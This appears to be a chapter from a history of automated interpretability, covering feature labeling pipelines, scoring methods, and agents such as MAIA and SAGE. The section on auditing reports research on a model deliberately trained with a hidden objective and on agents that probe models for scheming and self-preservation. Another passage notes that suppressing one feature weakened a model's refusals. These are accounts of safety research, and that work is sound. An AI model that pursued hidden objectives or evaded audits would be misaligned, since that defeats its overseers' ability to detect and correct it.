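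Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each feature's activation is distributed over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

Here p_t is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t in its top-activating examples. A feature active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features, and stayed lower in the randomized models. Only the trained models had many features that were active on a wide range of tokens and still fit their explanations.

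For this reason Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned, not that dictionaries find nothing in trained models. They recommend a randomized model as a routine comparison. They also write that the scores in the one-layer study effectively separated random from trained models. That is true of the test of promoted tokens, but the appendix reports the opposite for activations.

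The comparison between features and neurons is still valid despite this, because both came from the same trained model. But high explanation scores are no longer evidence that features are the model's real units. That evidence has to come from changing features and observing the output, as in the tests with Arabic text and with Alice's snack.

### Doubts about usefulness

Even if a dictionary finds units that the model uses, it may not help anyone do something they couldn't do before. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether dictionaries help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training examples. Classifiers built on dictionary features did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the whole activation vector. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower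 priority, though it still considered them a useful tool.

Earlier tests had used weaker baselines. Gao and colleagues looked for detectors of 61 known properties of text and compared the best single feature with the best single coordinate of the residual stream. A probe is a stronger baseline because it can combine all the coordinates and is trained on labeled examples of the exact concept in question.

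Some researchers replied that dictionaries were the wrong tool for this job. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering unknown concepts but much less useful for acting on known ones. Before training a probe for harmful intent, someone has to think of the concept and collect examples, which is much the same limit as Network Dissection's fixed list, while a dictionary can be trained without either step. I find this division of labor persuasive, but it makes the explanations more important, because a person looking for something unexpected among millions of features has little besides their labels to guide the search.

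## EleutherAI's open pipeline, 2024: labeling whole dictionary releases

In July 2024, Caden Juang and others at EleutherAI released an open-source library that labeled dictionary features using openly available models. They estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. In October, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The library is now called delphi, and other groups use it to label features and compare dictionaries.

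### From activations to labels

The October pipeline writes a label in three steps:

1. Run 10 million tokens of public text through the subject model and record where each feature is active.
2. Pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature is active, including some where it is only weakly active.
3. Mark the active tokens, list their activations after each passage, and ask Llama 3.1 70B for a short description of the pattern.

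Unlike in OpenAI's format, the explainer reads ordinary sentences.

The second step has a large effect on the label. For one Gemma feature, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A sample from the whole range of activations also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the label that covered them did much better in tests. For another feature, the wider sample led to a muddled label about prepositions and possession, while the strongest examples clearly showed that it was about food. On average, the wider sample led to slightly better labels.

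The choice of explainer mattered less. Labels from Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human scored about the same, although the human labeled only 100 features. Labels from Llama 3.1 8B scored somewhat worse. In July, EleutherAI found that asking the explainer to reason step by step made models overthink and write vaguer labels, but in October it hardly changed the scores.

Many labels are vague. Paulo and colleagues took one sentence from their data and printed the labels of several features active on it, without selecting for good labels. One label was about feminine pronouns and nouns. Another was "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers most nouns. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, tried to fix this by having the explainer write in a structured language instead of free text. Their labels were as accurate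 as free-text ones, but shorter and more consistent.

Some features get no label because they activate too rarely. In Gemma dictionaries with 131,000 features per layer, 15% of the features were never active on the 10 million tokens. With the Pile, which is closer to the text used to train those dictionaries, 1% were never active.

### Detection and fuzzing on the same ten passages

In simulation scoring, a model uses an explanation to predict a feature's activation at every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that this is the wrong emphasis for a dictionary feature, which is inactive on nearly all text. Such a feature varies mostly between zero and nonzero, so they treat the explanation as a classifier that predicts whether the feature is active.

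In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and a passage, then decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the scorer reads a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the explanation. The marks are on the active tokens if the feature is active in the passage, and on arbitrary tokens otherwise.

Suppose a feature is active on the word "is" only in software instructions, but the explainer describes it as just "the verb 'is'". The passages and answers below are invented. Bold type shows the marks, which the scorer sees only in fuzzing.

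| Passage | Feature active? | Detection answer | Fuzzing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file **is** saved automatically. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A password **is** required to log in. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| This option **is** off by default. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The server **is** restarted every night. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each user **is** given a key. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dinner is ready, so wash your **hands**. | No | Yes (wrong) | No |
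| My **sister** is taller than me. | No | Yes (wrong) | No |
| The museum is closed on **Mondays**. | No | Yes (wrong) | No |
| She is the best **player** they have. | No | Yes (wrong) | No |
| We walked **home** in the rain. | No | No | No |

Both tests use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active passages the scorer accepts and the share of inactive passages it rejects. Fuzzing gives (5/5 + 5/5)/2, or 1.0. Detection gives (5/5 + 1/5)/2, or 0.6, and guessing would give 0.5. A better explanation, "the verb 'is' in software instructions", would score 1.0 on both tests. Fuzzing doesn't distinguish the two explanations because none of the marks in the inactive passages is on an "is", so it never tests whether the scorer accepts "is" in a sentence about dinner.

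One Gemma feature is active on "is" in sentences like "this is technically correct syntax", and its label described verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests.

Fuzzing also depends on how hard the wrong marks are to spot. The July version marked the wrong tokens in passages where the feature was active, and EleutherAI reported that the scorer failed badly at rejecting these marks. The same post describes another test, in which a model writes ten passages that should activate the feature according to the explanation. For a significant fraction of explanations, the passages didn't activate the feature. This is a tougher test of precision than using random text, because random text rarely contains a near miss.

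### Two cheaper tests, and how well they all agree

Surprisal scoring uses a language model's ability to predict text. If an explanation is good, reading it first should make an activating passage less surprising. The scorer computes the log-probability of the passage x after the explanation z, and again after a fixed default, "Various unrelated sentences":

gain = log p(x | z) − log p(x | default)

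If a passage about bank branches has a log-probability of −60 after the default and −52 after "text about banking", the gain is 8. The final score is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage has a larger gain than a randomly chosen inactive one.

Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. A small 400-million-parameter model turns the explanation and the passages into vectors, and the score is the probability that an activating passage is closer to the query than an inactive one. This works for topics but less well for individual words. One Gemma feature was active on "plus", and its label described logical operators and conjunctions. The label did well on simulation but got an embedding score of only 0.43, because a sentence about potato bread that starts with "Plus" isn't similar in meaning to a description of conjunctions.

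Paulo and colleagues compared the tests on 800 explanations. They also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted passages. The costs are their estimates for scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, using Llama 70B for all but the embedding test:

| Test | Rank correlation with simulation | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | – | 0.60 | $3,600 or $18,700 |
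| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 | $676 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 | $588 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 | $50 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 | not estimated |

The lower simulation price is for OpenAI's faster version, which researchers can't use with the best closed models. Fuzzing costs at most a fifth as much as that version, and its scores match human judgments better than simulation scores do. Surprisal and embedding scores mostly agree with each other (0.79), and both methods seem best suited to filtering out bad explanations in a first pass.

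Typical scores were modest. The larger Gemma dictionaries had median scores of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and EleutherAI's own Llama dictionaries had 0.81 and 0.83. Neurons scored between 0.53 and 0.62, even after the researchers kept only the most active ones at each token. Random explanations scored 0.51, and explanations of a dictionary with random directions scored about 0.55. The last baseline randomizes the dictionary but not the subject model, so it doesn't address Heap and colleagues' objection that dictionaries trained on randomized models also score well.

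### What intervention scoring caught

Some features have no simple pattern in their inputs but a clear effect on the output. In July EleutherAI found a feature that was active on assorted function words and punctuation, which Llama could not explain. The feature made tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself" more likely. In the October study, a Gemma feature made the model write words about reputation, but its input-based explanation scored only 0.6 on detection.

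Intervention scoring tests explanations of effects. The researchers amplify the feature while the subject model continues a prompt, and also let the model continue the prompt normally. A scorer reads each continuation and completes the sentence "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". The score is the average of

log p(explanation | text with the feature amplified) − log p(explanation | normal text)

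If the scorer gives "reputation" a log-probability of −2 after the amplified text and −7 after the normal text, that prompt contributes 5. The explanation comes from a list of the tokens whose probability rose most on prompts not used for scoring.

A strong enough intervention can make any model repeat one word, and that repetition is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of each intervention so that all of them changed the next-token probabilities by the same amount, measured by KL divergence.

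In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, trained features had clearly higher intervention scores than random directions or shuffled explanations. These scores correlated slightly negatively with fuzzing scores, and many features that scored poorly on fuzzing had effects that were easy to explain. A low score on input tests can therefore mean that the pipeline explained what activates a feature when its effect on the output was easier to explain. The advantage over the baselines was mostly in later layers. Features in early layers had consistently low intervention scores, probably because so much computation separates them from the output.

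### Who labeled which release

Paulo and colleagues estimated that labeling cost $200 per million labels, so anyone who trained a dictionary could afford to label it. This was timely because large public dictionaries also appeared in 2024.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released Google DeepMind's dictionaries for every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for some layers of the 27B model. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, released 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,000 or 128,000 features each. Neuronpedia hosts the labels, so a researcher can look up a feature without running a model. The people who trained a dictionary are often not the people who labeled it:

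| Dictionaries | Subject model | Labels | Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | EleutherAI, with Neuronpedia | Llama 3.1 70B |
| EleutherAI's own | Llama 3.1 8B | EleutherAI, with Neuronpedia | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | Neuronpedia | GPT-4o mini |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Neuronpedia | GPT-4o mini |
| OpenAI's | GPT-2 small | Neuronpedia | GPT-4o mini |

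The last three rows are based on Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), who used GPT-4o mini in their study to match the labels on Neuronpedia. The dictionaries EleutherAI used for Gemma 2 9B have about 6.9 million features across the model's 42 layers, though some are too rare to label.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) is larger still, covering every layer of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. The dictionaries for six of those models alone contain about 30 million features. At EleutherAI's prices, labeling those features would cost about $6,000, and checking every label by fuzzing would cost about $200,000.

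Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for stored fuzzing results on Neuronpedia and found only one dictionary with many of them, for a layer of GPT-2 small. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, 12 of the first 1,200 features had any.

Labeling a release also requires suitable text. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope were both trained on proprietary data, so outsiders have to substitute public text. The 15% of Gemma features that did not activate on EleutherAI's text suggest that a substitute can fail to activate some features.

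Other research has since used the labels and scores. *Group-SAE* (2024) used detection and fuzzing to compare ways of training dictionaries with less compute, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as both explainer and scorer for 64 features per dictionary. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used the same scores to argue for transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input.

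Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a model to generate a label from a feature's direction, without any text that activates the feature. They used Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope 2 as training data, but had to filter them first because the labels varied so much in reliability. The best version agreed with Neuronpedia's label for 52% of unseen features that passed the same filter. The model also learns any labeling errors that the filter misses.

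### Labels that describe the wrong side of a feature

People often use labels to choose a feature for steering, which means amplifying it to change what the model writes. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether ordinary labels are any good for this. They compared them with labels based on a feature's effects, which they produced in two ways:

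- Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last vector into token scores. The explainer reads the tokens at the top and bottom of the list.
- Token change amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores moved most.

Neither method has to search a large corpus for activating text. For the output test, the subject model wrote three sets of texts, one with the feature amplified and two with other random features amplified. GPT-4o mini then judged which set matched the label, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

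For features in Gemma 2's residual stream, the judge was right 49% of the time with ordinary labels, 57% with vocabulary projection and 55% with token change. The gap was much larger in some other dictionaries. Ordinary labels did best on the input test, in which a model wrote sentences that should and shouldn't activate the feature. Combining input and output evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

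In one of their examples, a feature activates on inputs about business and competition and promotes words about war. Together, the input and output labels suggest "trade war" or "bidding war", which neither would convey alone. The output-based labels also helped the researchers find inputs that activate some Gemma features that had seemed dead.

So the published labels are a reasonable guide to what activates a feature but a poor guide to what amplifying it will do. Output-based labels have a weakness too. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured how often a feature's direction promotes a coherent group of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features did this in the first layers, but over half did in the last. Many early features were instead closely tied to particular input tokens. The exact shares depend on the researchers' choice of cut-offs, but the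 trend with depth held when they varied them.

### Which scores notice a bad explanation

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the scores used to judge explanations. A good score should fall when a correct explanation is made much worse, so they damaged concepts that matched a unit in two ways. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow, and the extra-labels test adds labels, which makes it too broad.

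Their example is a unit that activates on pets. Recall gives a perfect score to both "pet" and "animal", while precision gives one to both "pet" and "dog". Intersection over union gives a perfect score only to "pet".

Five of the 18 metrics passed both tests: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and AUPRC, which summarizes precision at every level of recall. But Pearson correlation failed when the researchers computed it on a mix of top-activating and random examples, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done. AUC also failed, which casts doubt on the surprisal and embedding scores that rely on it.

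Detection and fuzzing have a related weakness because Paulo and colleagues test on equal numbers of active and inactive passages. Suppose a feature is active on one passage in 10,000, and its explanation fits every active passage but also 1% of inactive ones. With 100 passages of each kind, the scorer would correctly classify about 100 active passages and 99 inactive ones, for a score of 0.995. In 10,000 passages of ordinary text, the explanation would fit about 101, but the feature would be active on only one of them. The explanation might be fine for someone who wants to know what a strong activation means, but it would be of little use for finding the passages that activate the feature.

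A high score on a balanced test is therefore weak evidence of whether a label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues also point out that passing the two checks is only a minimum requirement.

### Scoring explanations without reading them

In October 2026 Chen found that, on some of the stored tests, a rule that does not use the explanation scores higher than the language models that are given it.

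Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small use windows of 17 tokens. The software cut each activating window around the token with the strongest activation, so that token is nearly always the ninth, and the ninth token is nearly always marked. In the inactive windows, the marks are elsewhere. On 1,001 stored runs for 500 random features, simply answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

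Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to guess the version. If the marks in the inactive windows were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880, which is no longer a clear win. A rule that only counted the marks didn't depend on their positions and scored 0.969, since inactive windows had more of them, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

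Other software has different cues. The current version of delphi no longer centers the windows by default, but it always marks the same position in inactive windows, and a rule that checks this position scored 0.978. In OpenAI's 2023 release, the five top-activating texts for each neuron come first in the file. Predicting that the neuron is active on those five and inactive on the rest gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 had no access to that order, so it can't have raised GPT-4's score.

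It is harder to tell whether any scorer used these shortcuts. The language models mostly didn't follow the ninth-token rule on fuzzing items where it gives the wrong answer, but each scorer had only 16 such items. The models may have used the number of marks to some extent. Chen also had a commercial decision model called Jev score 49 features on the stored windows and on new ones without the position cue. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the features stayed in roughly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.732). A shuffled explanation scored only 0.013 on the new windows, so Jev's scores clearly depended on the explanations.

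In Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing tests, random explanations scored at chance. A scorer that relied only on the marks would have done equally well with any explanation, so comparisons between labels on the same test are probably still somewhat informative. A figure like 0.84 is informative only if it is reported with the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, as Chen recommends.

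## MAIA, 2024: agents that run their own experiments

EleutherAI's pipeline writes each label once, from a fixed set of passages. Someone studying a feature by hand would also test their explanation on new inputs. If they thought the feature responded to "is" in software instructions, they would try "is" in a sentence about dinner. An interpretability agent automates this testing. It is a language model with tools for choosing new inputs, running them through the subject model and revising its explanation. OpenAI's 2023 software could already revise an explanation after testing counterexamples, but an agent also decides which experiments to run and when to stop.

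This raised the standard for explanations, which now had to survive deliberate attempts to refute them as well as predict activations on a sample of text or images.

### FIND: functions with known answers

Nobody knows for certain what a real neuron represents, so it is hard to tell whether an agent has explained one correctly. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 functions with known behavior and tested agents on them. Some functions do arithmetic or rearrange letters. Others imitate neurons by having a language model rate how closely a word relates to a hidden concept. Some have exceptions, such as one that returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia.

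For one function, the hidden concept was road transport. GPT-4 first tried six words, of which "car" scored 0.98 and the other five almost zero. It then tried other vehicles, and "bus" scored 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41, "train" 0.13 and "airplane" 0.001. GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. That is nearly right, but it includes trains, which had scored low in GPT-4's own test.

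Schwettmann and colleagues compared the agent with a one-shot method, in which GPT-4 wrote a description from ten example inputs alone. In a third setting, the agent started with the examples and could then experiment. To score a description, another model chose which of three test cases fitted it, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

| What the function computes | One-shot | Agent alone | Agent with examples |
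|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to a hidden concept | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Facts, such as a country's capital | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The agent alone did much worse than the one-shot method on hidden concepts. It tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function for arachnids, whereas the ten examples always included two relevant words. Experiments helped on facts, and they helped most when the agent also had the examples. The best agent still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, often because it missed an exception.

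### How MAIA investigates a neuron

Several of the same MIT researchers then built MAIA, a GPT-4V-based agent for interpreting image networks (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*). Rott Shaham said in MIT CSAIL's article *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* that the goal was "an AI researcher that can conduct interpretability experiments autonomously".

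MAIA writes short Python programs that combine these tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Neuron | Returns the neuron's activation on each image and highlights the active region |
| Top images | Finds the 15 ImageNet validation images that activate the neuron most |
| Image generator | Makes new images from text, using Stable Diffusion |
| Image editor | Changes one thing in an image, using InstructPix2Pix |
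| Describe and summarize | Asks a new copy of GPT-4V, which doesn't know MAIA's hypotheses, what the images show or have in common |
| Log | Saves results for later experiments |

In one of the paper's examples, MAIA tests a neuron on a pet and a child wearing bow ties. The run below is based on that idea, but the details and activations are invented:

1. MAIA looks at the top images. They show men in evening dress, with the area around the neck highlighted. It lists three hypotheses: bow ties, formal clothing and necks.
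2. It generates a dog in a bow tie (activation 8.9), a child in a bow tie (9.2) and a man in a suit with a long tie (1.4). Formal clothing and necks now look unlikely.
3. It edits the picture of the child, replacing the bow tie with a plain shirt. The activation falls from 9.2 to 0.8.
4. It tests whether "bow ties" is too narrow. A hair ribbon tied in a bow scores 7.5 and a butterfly scores 0.6.
5. It revises the hypothesis to "bows", tests a gift with a bow on it (7.1), and returns that label with a longer description.

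MILAN and CLIP-Dissect use only the kind of evidence gathered in the first step. The edit in the third step is especially informative because the two pictures are supposed to differ only in the bow tie. But MAIA edits the image and doesn't change the neuron's activation to see how the network's output responds, so its labels are still claims about what activates a neuron.

MAIA's image tools didn't always follow instructions. When told to remove an object, the editor sometimes removed the wrong one or changed too much of the picture, which could lead MAIA to a wrong conclusion. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore told MAIA to ask for replacements instead of removals. The generator had similar trouble with requests to leave something out, such as a flagpole without a flag.

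### Comparison with MILAN and human experts

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 units each from ResNet-152, DINO and CLIP's image network. Eight interpretability researchers labeled a quarter of the units using MAIA's tools. They needed a median of seven rounds per unit, and up to 39 for difficult ones.

Each neuron had labels from MAIA, MILAN and the researchers. To test each label, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that should activate the neuron if the label was right and seven that should not, which gave 42 prompts per neuron. For each label, another copy of GPT-4 then picked from all 42 the seven that fitted best and the seven that fitted worst. DALL-E 3 drew the images. Pooling the prompts makes it possible to catch incomplete labels. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but its label mentions only trains, a dog prompt written for another label may be among the worst seven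 and still activate the neuron.

The first number in each cell is the average activation on images that should activate the neuron, and the second is the average on images that should not:

| Source of the labels | ResNet-152 | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 2.99 / 1.42 | 2.79 / 1.74 | 1.03 / −0.32 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.37 / 1.14 | 3.36 / 1.55 | 0.46 / −0.20 |
| MAIA | 3.50 / 1.33 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 1.93 / −0.22 |
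| Researchers | 4.15 / 1.34 | 3.29 / 1.89 | 2.75 / −0.55 |

The DINO column averages the paper's results for individual layers, because some of its printed averages don't match them.

MAIA beat MILAN on all three networks, but its advantage over CLIP-Dissect is much less clear. MAIA did far better than CLIP-Dissect only on DINO. On ResNet-152 and CLIP, the gap between the two kinds of image was slightly larger with CLIP-Dissect's labels, which need no experiments. The averages also depend heavily on the few layers with large activations, and the researchers' row covers fewer neurons than the others.

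In a test of the descriptions, people read one and chose which of four sets of photographs activated the neuron, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Every method described the same 25 neurons per network. On ResNet-152, people were right 66% of the time with MILAN's descriptions, 79% with MAIA's and 85% with those written by expert researchers using the same tools as MAIA. On DINO, the figures were 48%, 67% and 81%.

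The team also built 85 synthetic neurons from a program that finds objects in images. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, or to one only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true answer and chose which of two labels was closer to it. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the researchers' label 53% of the time. But the program can find only simple, nameable things, so this test excluded neurons that detect edges or the spoke pattern that flowers share with bicycle wheels.

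Removing either the top images or the image generator made MAIA's labels worse on average. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 improved them overall, though DALL-E 3 also generated the test images, which may have favored that version.

### Spurious features and bias

Rott Shaham and colleagues tried MAIA on two practical tasks. In the first, they trained a ResNet-18 to recognize four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed usually had the same kind of background. The network partly learned the backgrounds, and its accuracy was only 73.1% on test pictures that paired breeds and backgrounds differently.

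They selected 50 informative neurons from the last layer and had MAIA test whether each one responded to a single breed regardless of background. MAIA kept 22. The team then trained a simple classifier on those neurons, using pictures with the original, misleading backgrounds:

| Neurons used | Number | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 selected neurons | 50 | 77.9% |
| Random choice | 22 | 70.5% |
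| Choice based on GPT-4V's one-shot descriptions | 23 | 69.0% |
| Choice based on MILAN's descriptions | 23 | 78.6% |
| MAIA's choice | 22 | 83.7% |

A classifier of the same size trained on pictures with balanced backgrounds reached 86.5%, and MAIA came close without such pictures. The comparison with GPT-4V is the most informative because MAIA runs on the same model. MAIA leads by nearly 15 points, but its experiments may not account for all of that lead. MAIA had instructions to look for backgrounds, while for the one-shot descriptions the researchers kept every neuron whose description mentioned dogs.

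The second task was to find biases in an ImageNet classifier. MAIA got the classifier's output for one class and searched for pictures of that class that the classifier gave a low probability. The paper gives examples but no success rate, and describes the results as broad failure categories. For some classes, such as flagpoles, MAIA found no difference between the pictures it tried.

### Agents for language-model features

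*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to dictionary features in language models. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that activate a feature most and writes several competing explanations. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, and SAGE measures how strongly it does. Depending on the result, GPT-5 accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another text. It can accept more than one explanation if the feature seems to respond to several things.

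Neuronpedia's method labeled one feature in a Qwen model as English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", got zero activation, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". For a Gemma feature about locks in computer code, SAGE tested "He turned the lock on the door" and found that ordinary locks don't activate the feature.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-shot method, using GPT-5 for both, on ten features from each of four layers in three models. In the first test, a model wrote new sentences from the explanation, and a sentence counted as a success if it reached half the feature's highest known activation. Averaged over the 12 layers, the success rate rose from 0.30 with one-shot labels to 0.59 with SAGE. The second test measured the correlation between predicted and real activations on other texts, which rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71.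 SAGE does something very similar to the first test while it revises an explanation, so the second is a more independent measure of the gain.

SAGE needs someone to choose a feature first. The 2026 system by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, whose revision loop appeared at the start of this history, can also search for one. A user might ask for features related to Spanish. The system then takes these steps:

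1. Collect prompts in Spanish and in other languages, and record every feature's activation on them.
2. Group prompts with similar activations, and test which features are more active in one group than in the rest.
3. Discard features with small differences, and have a language model screen the remaining ones.
4. Pass the best candidates to the revision loop.

For Romance languages, the statistical search returned 2,453 candidates, and the language model kept 18. The features it kept were clearly more active on the target languages than on random text. In a small transformer trained on Python code, the search also found two of four neurons that other researchers had identified by hand. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that the manual analysis took about a day and their search under two minutes.

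The evidence that revision improves the explanations is weaker, because revised explanations beat one-shot labels about as often as they would in a random ranking, or less often.

The system can also test how a feature affects a model's behavior. It found a feature related to explosives in Gemma 2 2B and strongly suppressed it in the version trained to follow instructions. The model then became less likely to refuse a hazardous request, but it still refused an unrelated one and answered harmless questions normally. This is evidence that the feature contributes to refusals, though it comes from only a few prompts.

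### Auditing a whole model

At Anthropic, agents began to investigate the behavior of whole models. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. Four months later, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, trentbrick and colleagues, 2025) described three agents that automate parts of such an audit.

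The first agent investigates a model by chatting with it, analyzing data and using interpretability tools. It can find the hidden objective, but its success rate is only 13%, according to an unofficial summary of *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. The second agent builds tests for a behavior that a researcher specifies, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. The third holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and looks for worrying behavior. It found seven of the ten behaviors that the researchers had implanted.

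A one-shot baseline is harder to define here, because a whole model has no short list of top-activating examples to summarize. The researchers instead counted how many implanted behaviors the agents found. As in FIND, the correct answers are known, but a deliberately implanted behavior may be easier or harder to find than one that arises accidentally. Finding a behavior also doesn't show which parts of the network produce it.

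Anthropic later released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted behaviors, partly because it was still unclear which tools were worth giving to auditing agents. Anthropic says it had already used these agents to help evaluate Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for behaviors such as scheming and self-preservation.

### Price, confirmation bias and repeatability

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the cost of their revision loop on 26 features, using GPT-4o mini:

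| Method | Model calls | Tokens | Time | Cost per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot label | 1 | 727 | 7 seconds | $0.0002 |
| Revision loop | 13 | 16,867 | 176 seconds | $0.0061 |

The difference in cost is trivial for one feature, but running the loop on all 6.9 million features in the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries that EleutherAI labeled would cost about $42,000, compared with about $1,400 for one-shot labels. For GPT-5.4, a stronger model, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando project 12 cents per feature, or over $800,000 for the same dictionaries. Their projection for GPT-4o mini is only a third of the cost they measured, so the real cost with GPT-5.4 could be higher too. SAGE uses about 26,500 tokens in a single turn. *AnyBottle*, an October 2026 paper that still uses MAIA to label visual concepts, limits the cost by telling the agent to conclude after 25 rounds. It also gives MAIA a shorter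 prompt so that smaller models can run it.

An agent may choose experiments that favor its hypothesis, even if it can run as many as it likes. In one of MAIA's runs, a generated underwater picture activated a neuron more than any of the top ImageNet images had. MAIA stopped there and wrote a label specific to that picture. If the neuron actually responded to anything blue, every underwater picture would still confirm the label "underwater scenes". Only a picture that the label excludes, such as one of a blue car, could show that the label is too narrow.

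MAIA's instructions may have worsened its confirmation bias. They tell it to update its hypotheses only if the new activations are higher than before, although an unexpectedly low activation can be just as informative. A separate copy of GPT-4V describes the images, which helps MAIA interpret its results more fairly, but MAIA still chooses the experiments. The matched negative prompts in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system are a more direct remedy, if they include the right near misses. Rott Shaham and colleagues say MAIA still needs human supervision to catch confirmation bias.

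Repeating an experiment can also give a different answer. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's example of a feature for informal French, two revisions of the explanation described colloquial French phrases and syntax in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. Each was tested on its own set of prompts. The prompts that should activate the feature did so 2.24 standard deviations more strongly than the controls for one revision, but 0.72 standard deviations less strongly for the other. The two explanations mean almost the same thing, so most of the difference probably comes from the prompts. Agents that revise their explanations after each test can easily respond to noise like this.

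MAIA's results also depend on the language model it uses. When Rott Shaham and colleagues ran it on Gemini 1.0 Pro, it reported an activation of 14.21 for a picture of a cat that it had never generated. Newer models are much more capable, and SAIA, a later agent based on MAIA, can use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025). But Schwettmann and colleagues warned in 2023 that companies retire old versions of their models, which makes studies hard to repeat exactly.

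## Transluce and Goodfire, from 2024: organizations built around automated interpretability

Until 2024, most of the people who automated interpretability worked at universities or at the companies whose models they studied. That year, Transluce, a nonprofit lab that gives its tools away, and Goodfire, a company that sells its own, began doing this work full time. Sarah Schwettmann, who had worked on MILAN, FIND and MAIA, was an author of Transluce's first release. Nick Cammarata, who had helped explain GPT-2's neurons at OpenAI, later joined Goodfire.

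Transluce's founders argued in their opening letter that understanding AI still took too much manual labor, and that companies building AI systems "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety" because their commercial priorities create a conflict of interest. They wanted auditing tools that outsiders could use and check.

### Twenty-five descriptions for each side of a neuron

On October 23, 2024, Transluce released descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) kept OpenAI's simulation scoring but generated many candidate descriptions for each neuron and chose the one with the best score.

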